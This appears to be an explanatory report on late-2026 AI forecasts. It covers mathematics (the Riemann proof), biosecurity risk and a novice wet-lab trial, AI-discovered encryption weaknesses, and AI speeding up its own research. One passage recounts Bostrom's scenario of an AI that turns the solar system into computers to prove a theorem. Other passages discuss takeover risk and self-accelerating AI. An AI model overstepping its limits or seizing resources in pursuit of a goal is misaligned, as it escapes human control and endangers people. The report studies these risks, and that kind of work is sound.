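Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the statement Mowshowitz reprints, he compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not yet deadly, but the same process might soon produce something that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

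Yudkowsky has a good argument about selection. After the earlier results, sceptics could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. OpenAI's success rate in October was 9%, which left a lot of room for such selection. A problem named beforehand is better evidence because it can't be chosen to fit the result, just as Brooks's fixed list of car forecasts is better evidence than a collection of failed ones. Snider (2026), who disagrees with Yudkowsky's pessimism, confirms in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky had named the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold in advance.

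But the problem's reputation in AI safety comes partly from a story about how a harmless goal could lead a very powerful system to do terrible things. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computers to do so. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces a similar story to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The story is no reason to think that finding a proof requires such a powerful system, and Claude found one with Alpöge's help and an ordinary amount of computing power.

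Williams thinks Yudkowsky's reading may be right but could also be completely wrong. The intelligence needed for the proof might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Cotra's results in August are consistent with this, since she judged automated wedding planning far off even as AI exceeded her expectations in mathematics. Hofstadter made the mistake Williams warns against when he assumed that a champion chess program would need general intelligence.

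The proof is strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. It is much less useful for choosing between Yudkowsky's and Williams's views, because either a broadly dangerous AI or one that excels only at mathematics and code could have produced it.

Snider accepts that very capable AI is probably close but thinks the order of events has been lucky. AI became superhuman at some kinds of research before it could act independently across the real world, although companies were training it for both. That would give people time to use AI for safety research before they have to deal with highly independent systems. This order is less reassuring for dangerous discoveries, because a person can use what the AI finds and take the real-world actions it can't yet take on its own.

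Yudkowsky limits his claim to things that can be tested, so he and Williams agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on how much can be tested. Williams himself notes that the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation used to make AI models more capable, and so might be an early sign of faster progress. A developer can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model better at predicting text, but learning whether the same change improves the largest models may take months and a great deal of computing power.

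## What did forecasters expect of AI in biology and cryptography, and what happened?

AI managed hard mathematics much sooner than most forecasters expected. In biology, it passed a difficult virology test more than five years before most of them expected, but that summer it gave beginners in a laboratory much less help than forecasters had predicted. Governments were planning for quantum computers, but researchers testing AI models found cryptographic weaknesses before anyone had built a quantum computer large enough to threaten encryption.

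### A virology test passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the largest study of how experts think AI could affect the risk of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. More than three-quarters of the specialists had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

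The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median specialist gave a 0.3% chance. The institute then asked for the same forecast under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

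Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 already matched them when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested it in April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

This was the usual error about benchmarks, but here the forecasters had also written down what the benchmark meant for the risk. Suppose one person held both median views. Her overall forecast should be an average of the risk with the ability and the risk without it:

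0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

where c is the chance she gives the ability and r is the risk if AI lacks it. Since r can't be negative, c can be at most 20%. She must have thought the ability unlikely to arrive in time to matter for 2028. Once it arrived, her own numbers implied that she should multiply her estimate of the risk by five.

In the second half of 2025, the institute asked 77 other superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3%, although the new question was slightly broader and o3's result had been public for months. Some of them may have trusted the safeguards that companies had added in the meantime. Or perhaps an AI matching virologists on a test seemed less alarming once it had happened and nothing else had changed.

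The specialists in the first study expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus, the median specialist expected a risk of 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Nobody will be able to score these risk forecasts soon. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

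### The companies' thresholds

AI companies use two main capability thresholds in biology. Anthropic's first, CB-1, is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its second, CB-2, is the ability to substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Only CB-2 involves a dangerous scientific breakthrough, because CB-1 concerns existing knowledge.

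Companies began treating the first threshold as reached in 2025, mostly as a precaution. That spring, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it later raised its rating for biological and chemical risk to high. Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not shown that the model had. Forecasting the date of such an announcement therefore requires predicting how cautious the company will be as well as how capable its model is.

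In autumn 2026 Anthropic's official position was still that its models had not crossed the second threshold, but it was becoming less sure. In June it judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short, though it considered this much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic changed the definition between those two judgements. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts and ignores other ways it might lead to a new weapon. The change is a problem for anyone who had forecast when Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed, because a model could meet the old definition but not the new one.

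Most users can't access all of these models' capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released in November, share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong restrictions on biology, and organisations that want to use Mythos for biomedical research have to apply for access.

Some experts have already tried to use the models in worrying ways. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". It is unclear from that wording whether they intended to make a weapon.

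### Beginners in a laboratory

A model that can explain why an experiment failed may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with the largest trial of its kind. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston and mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

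For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in an equipped laboratory. They had five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Staff taught them safety and, before randomly assigning them to groups, how to use AI models, but gave them no instruction in biology. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

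The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it.

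They then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. The model's best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

The trial could not narrow this down because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI made no difference.

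### Forecasts of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its 77 forecasters to predict the result before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives their median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
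| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely, but it still showed that these forecasts were too high. If 27% of such beginners could have succeeded with AI, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about one in 250.

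The virologists were the least accurate, but much of their error had nothing to do with AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual share. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they were learning it. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. Both figures are within the range that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but they may not have been far wrong about how much AI multiplied a beginner's chances.

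The superforecasters came closest, as they had on climate technology, and again because they expected less than the specialists did. But the groups in this survey were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected little change if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

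### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Those forecasts make sense if the main obstacle was practical skill, which people usually acquire by watching and doing. The participants' views partly support that explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who had AI found it less useful in the last week than in the second. However, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

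But some of the failures began on a computer, where participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method for one task before starting the laboratory work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

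Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Seventeen of the 29 failed even with a plan that could have worked.

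The AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast of 7% for 2026, but it doesn't measure what beginners would achieve now, because it covers only the advice in transcripts.

Other evidence shows a larger effect on plans than on laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. But a few people in the 2025 trial succeeded without AI, so without a comparison group such successes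 are weak evidence that AI helped. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Trials are slow compared with AI development. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors recalls that companies released four frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to learn what benchmark scores mean in practice.

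Until 2025, companies could use benchmarks to rule out danger, because a model that scored worse than experts was unlikely to be able to replace them. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. The threshold on new weapons is even harder to test. Researchers would have to recruit teams of experts instead of students, decide what counts as success in research that nobody has done before, and avoid creating the danger they were trying to measure.

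### Planning for quantum computers

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to calculate, could solve this problem quickly, but no such computer exists yet.

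Governments have therefore based their timetables for replacing this encryption on forecasts of when a quantum computer might break it. A 2022 White House memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, and in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chose the same target year. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

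A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca explains why governments wanted to start long before the danger arrived. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them later, so there is a problem if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the messages must stay secret, y is how many years the switch will take, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose an office in 2026 has messages that must stay secret for ten years, and needs seven years to switch. If a quantum computer arrives in 2041, z is 15, and the messages from the last two years before the switch will become readable too early.

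The weak point is z, which should be the time until anyone can break the encryption by any means, including a new mathematical idea on an ordinary computer. Planners mostly treated it as the time until a quantum computer arrives. A quantum computer would give some warning, because engineers have to build larger and larger machines first. If someone broke the encryption in 2028, every recorded message from the previous ten years would be exposed, and the office would be five years from finishing its switch.

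### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers have long known that a new idea could break a cipher, so they publish their designs and invite others to attack them for years before anyone relies on them. HAWK was going through this process as a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model had worked with one researcher to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

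Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. An attacker who can make a trillion attempts a second would need about ten billion billion years to try all 2^128 possibilities for a 128-bit scheme, but seven months for a 64-bit one.

Comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the difference, because the reviewers also had other work and other candidates to examine. Still, they had missed the attack, and a criminal group or a small government could easily have afforded the cost of finding it. HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery protected people who might have relied on it later. Applying the same method to a scheme already in use would have put its users at risk.

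### The statement of 5 December

Four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in encryption that people were already using. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". A company can fix an ordinary software bug by correcting its code, but to fix these weaknesses it has to replace the encryption method.

The companies wrote that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics. Their own switch to those standards had been several years away, but they now plan it for the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users or company staff develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

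OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected methods. Neither the companies nor the US government has explained whether the weaknesses merely undermine some assumptions or break the encryption completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Online, people speculated that banks were days or weeks from disaster. According to a summary by the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

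Johnson infers from the companies' wording that their technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern encryption. That may be right, but the wording doesn't establish it, because even a complete break might pose no immediate threat to the public if only two companies and a government knew about it and guarded it well. The companies have cut years from their own timetable, which suggests that they don't expect the present situation to last.

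Part of the confusion came from a separate paper that Anthropic had published days earlier. It describes theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of them, ML-KEM, is among the standards that everyone is supposed to be switching to. Johnson reports that the weaknesses are too small to justify abandoning it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has announced no plan to do so. Still, the post-quantum methods are newer than the ones they replace, and AI has now found unexpected weaknesses in both.

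Governments responded to the undisclosed findings before the public knew where they came from. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. The timetable for the switch had been based on forecasts of quantum hardware, but now it also had to allow for what an AI model might find.

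There is no obvious earlier forecast to score this result against. The best-known forecasting questions about AI and mathematics covered famous conjectures, and those about hacking covered contest scores or companies' ratings of their own models. A high probability on any of these would have been some evidence that such a result was coming, but none covered when AI would find a weakness in encryption that people rely on. The surprise therefore can't be measured in bits, unlike the surprise at the olympiad gold medal.

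### From a discovery to harm

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate how much AI would change the overall risk of a biological attack. He considers only individuals and very small groups who might try to start an epidemic. They would have to identify a suitable virus, make it, and carry out an attack without being caught, and they could fail at any of these steps. His model mostly multiplies the number of people who could do all this by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attempt would grow into an epidemic.

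Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus, and also helps them plan. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less because he thinks most of the newly capable people would be less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it.

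These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 0.6%. The 2025 trial also provides no evidence that AI had met his condition by then. It found no increase in the share of beginners who completed the core tasks, and those tasks left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and putting the steps together. But his model explains why a large improvement in one ability can raise the risk only slightly. If AI makes one stage ten times easier but people still fail at the next, few more attacks will succeed.

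A mathematical attack on encryption has fewer stages. Once someone has a correct method, the discovery is complete. It requires no manual skill or special materials, and anyone who obtains it can copy it for free. Using it may still be difficult. An attack that reduces a key's effective strength from 128 bits to 110 still leaves it far beyond the reach of any existing computer. Even a practical attack is useless to someone who can't intercept the messages, though a government or a well-organised criminal group may already be able to.

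OpenAI's and Anthropic's own risk ratings fit the idea that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the result, though the comparison is rough because the companies define their levels differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, its highest risk level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same month, Anthropic still thought its best model could not replace experts in designing biological weapons.

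Forecasters also get more warning in biology than in cryptography. In biology, models first passed written tests, then helped people write plans, and researchers could measure how far beginners got in a laboratory before anyone succeeded at something dangerous. In cryptography, a model may go from no useful result to a finished attack in a few days, and the people who find the attack have good reason to keep it secret. The clearest public warning before December was the attack on HAWK, a scheme that was not yet in use.

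## When is general scientific ability expected, and what could delay it?

General scientific ability covers every part of a scientist's job: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, interpreting the results and persuading other scientists. By late 2026 scientists were using AI for all of these, but very little for physical work.

### The parts of research

Scientists still mostly decide for themselves what to study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

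Academic scientists ask AI for ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked what they should investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited it and building a toolkit for exact calculations from the results. Claude found uses for these calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Claude's suggested connections were often correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

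Hypotheses are becoming easier to produce than to test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

The best-known AI result in an experimental science is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Two of the model's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 can replace an experiment, but it works only on proteins, and biologists had chosen the question it answers decades earlier.

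AI agents can run experiments on computers. At OpenAI they write code, monitor training runs and fix technical problems. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

AI does much less in laboratories. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and scores research tasks by how well AI could do them in theory. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, the top-scoring fifth of tasks had a share of Claude's use two to four times its share of researchers' time. Researchers hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

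Machines have done laboratory science on a small scale for years. In 2009 Ross King and his colleagues described a robot called Adam that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and ran experiments to test them. Adam covered more of the scientific process than AlphaFold 2, but only for the kind of question its makers had chosen and equipped it to answer.

Data analysis was the most common use of Claude in research, at 34% of use in the ordinary version and 48% in Claude Code, the version for programmers. But Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

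AI also does much of the writing scientists use to persuade each other. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages in the ChatGPT study. But a well-written paper does not show that its result is true. A computer can check a formal proof, but somebody usually has to repeat an experiment to confirm a laboratory result.

### What the forecasts are about

None of the main current forecasts is about exactly this ability. The table shows the closest ones.

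| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of AI experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| US adults | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
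| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | Same | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The expert panel's definition is stricter than the table shows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that such a system existed. It would have to be on sale, beat the professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system could meet this definition without being able to run a laboratory. It could also be excellent at science and still fail the definition because it was mediocre in other professions,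 such as law.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by their conditional forecasts gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The panel answered just before the first of the year's famous mathematical results, and its experts had already been too cautious about a hard programming benchmark.

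A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than general scientific ability, because one discovery is enough. Someone who counts AlphaFold 2 could argue that AI made such a discovery years ago, although people directed that work. The percentages in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) are the shares of people who expect the ability by 2030, not estimates of its probability. If everyone thought the chance was 60%, 100% might answer yes.

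Over half of the 1,334 staff who responded thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of US workers expected that of their own jobs. The staff may know more than the public about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first of these targets.

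By "intern", OpenAI means a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent human interventions are consistent with that definition, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether its system met it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

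The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, expected AI to take over coding in 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. By August Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI would pass the project's test for replacing human researchers before 2029. In November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all put that milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress much.

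Different definitions explain part of the spread, since replacing AI researchers requires no wet laboratory or legal skill. But definitions can't reconcile the project's last forecast with the panel's. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet the project gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts gave the easier event about 20% by 2039. The panel's conditions about price and general agreement might add a few years, but not decades. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still forecast very different dates.

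### Four reasons to expect delay

Someone can accept everything AI has done in mathematics and still expect general scientific ability to take decades, because physical experiments take time, data are scarce, computers can't check most scientific results, and good judgement is hard to train.

Physical time matters because it limits what faster thinking can achieve. If experiments take up a share f of a project, and AI makes all the other work s times as fast, the whole project becomes

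1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. Suppose a one-year project includes six months of experiments. Making the rest ten times as fast shortens it to 6.6 months, and even instant thinking could not get it below six.

Laboratories can save time by running experiments in parallel, especially with robots, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose a project needs ten three-month experiments in a row, and each result determines which of two experiments comes next. Running them one after another takes two and a half years. A laboratory could finish in three months by running every possible experiment at once, but it would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. Robots also can't shorten a study of how a drug affects people over five years.

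Simulations can replace some experiments, as AlphaFold 2's predictions do, and some fields need no physical experiments. Anthropic's economists estimated that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it as much as 15 or 16 times. They present these as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Scientists in general report a much smaller gain today. Those surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which would make someone with a 40-hour week about 1.2 times as fast.

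The most ambitious forecasts can come true only if experiments change. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* follows a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of powerful AI. By the formula above, this tenfold speed-up is impossible if more than a tenth of today's research time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, run in parallel or skip.

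Few other questions in biology also have as much data as AlphaFold 2 had for protein structures, which biologists had been collecting in a shared database for about 50 years. Simulations can supply plenty of data where scientists know the underlying laws and can run the calculations. Where scientists don't know the laws or have them wrong, the simulated data will contain the same mistakes. Robotic laboratories can collect real data day and night, but someone has to build and equip them for each kind of experiment.

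As AI produces more, people spend more time checking its work. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists spend a lot of time verifying AI's output and are tending to choose safer questions. AI companies have the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

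Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so humans don't have to read everything. Experiments can also serve as checks, since a predicted reaction either happens or doesn't. A robotic laboratory could therefore give an AI system automatic feedback to learn from, but each attempt might take days or weeks, compared with seconds for a formal proof.

Judgement is hard to train because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and nobody learns what scientists would have found by pursuing the questions they passed over. Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise, which suggests that AI has not made judgement plentiful.

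An AI system can manage with less judgement, though, when each attempt takes little time and effort. OpenAI's October results came from trying thousands of mathematical problems, so nobody had to know beforehand which ones it could solve. That approach would be impractical if every attempt took a year of laboratory work. People can also supply the judgement themselves. Science would then speed up a great deal, although AI would still lack general scientific ability.

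All four obstacles are much smaller in theoretical and computational fields than in medicine, for example, so they are better reasons to expect AI to master some sciences long before others than to expect slow progress everywhere. A forecast of general scientific ability has to account for the slow fields too.

### AI research that speeds itself up

AI research has fewer of these obstacles because its experiments run on computers and developers can score many of the results automatically. If AI speeds up this research, better models will arrive sooner and may find ways around the obstacles in other sciences.

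The best evidence that this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

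The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

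Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and the growth in compute doesn't change, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
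2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model, the speed at which they find better methods is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute, tripling that speed takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.
3. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, Cotra arrived at a total of about ten times.

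Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close, but such answers are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's result also depends on the square in the second step. If experiment compute matters more than labour, even ten times the labour would not be enough.

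Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has argued that faster coding may speed up research much less than it appears to, because other work becomes the bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time on that other work and could not shorten it, even instant coding would only double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

OpenAI's figures show heavy use of AI more clearly than faster progress. In mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and each researcher was running more experiments on average than at any time since records began in January 2025. But the first figure measures hours worked rather than useful results, and the rise in experiments may be partly due to OpenAI having much more computing power than in 2025. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these numbers.

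Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it does not imply that AI is doing the research alone. Kavukcuoglu's statement is weaker evidence than METR's estimate because an executive has reasons to make his company's progress sound impressive.

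The AI Futures forecasters trusted METR's estimate enough to change their dates. They calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated in several ways, and most of the results put AI's replacement of human researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028. Those results are not independent, because most start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data.

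Cotra points out that simply extrapolating a self-reinforcing speed-up would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the next one. A single year of data from one company is very little evidence.

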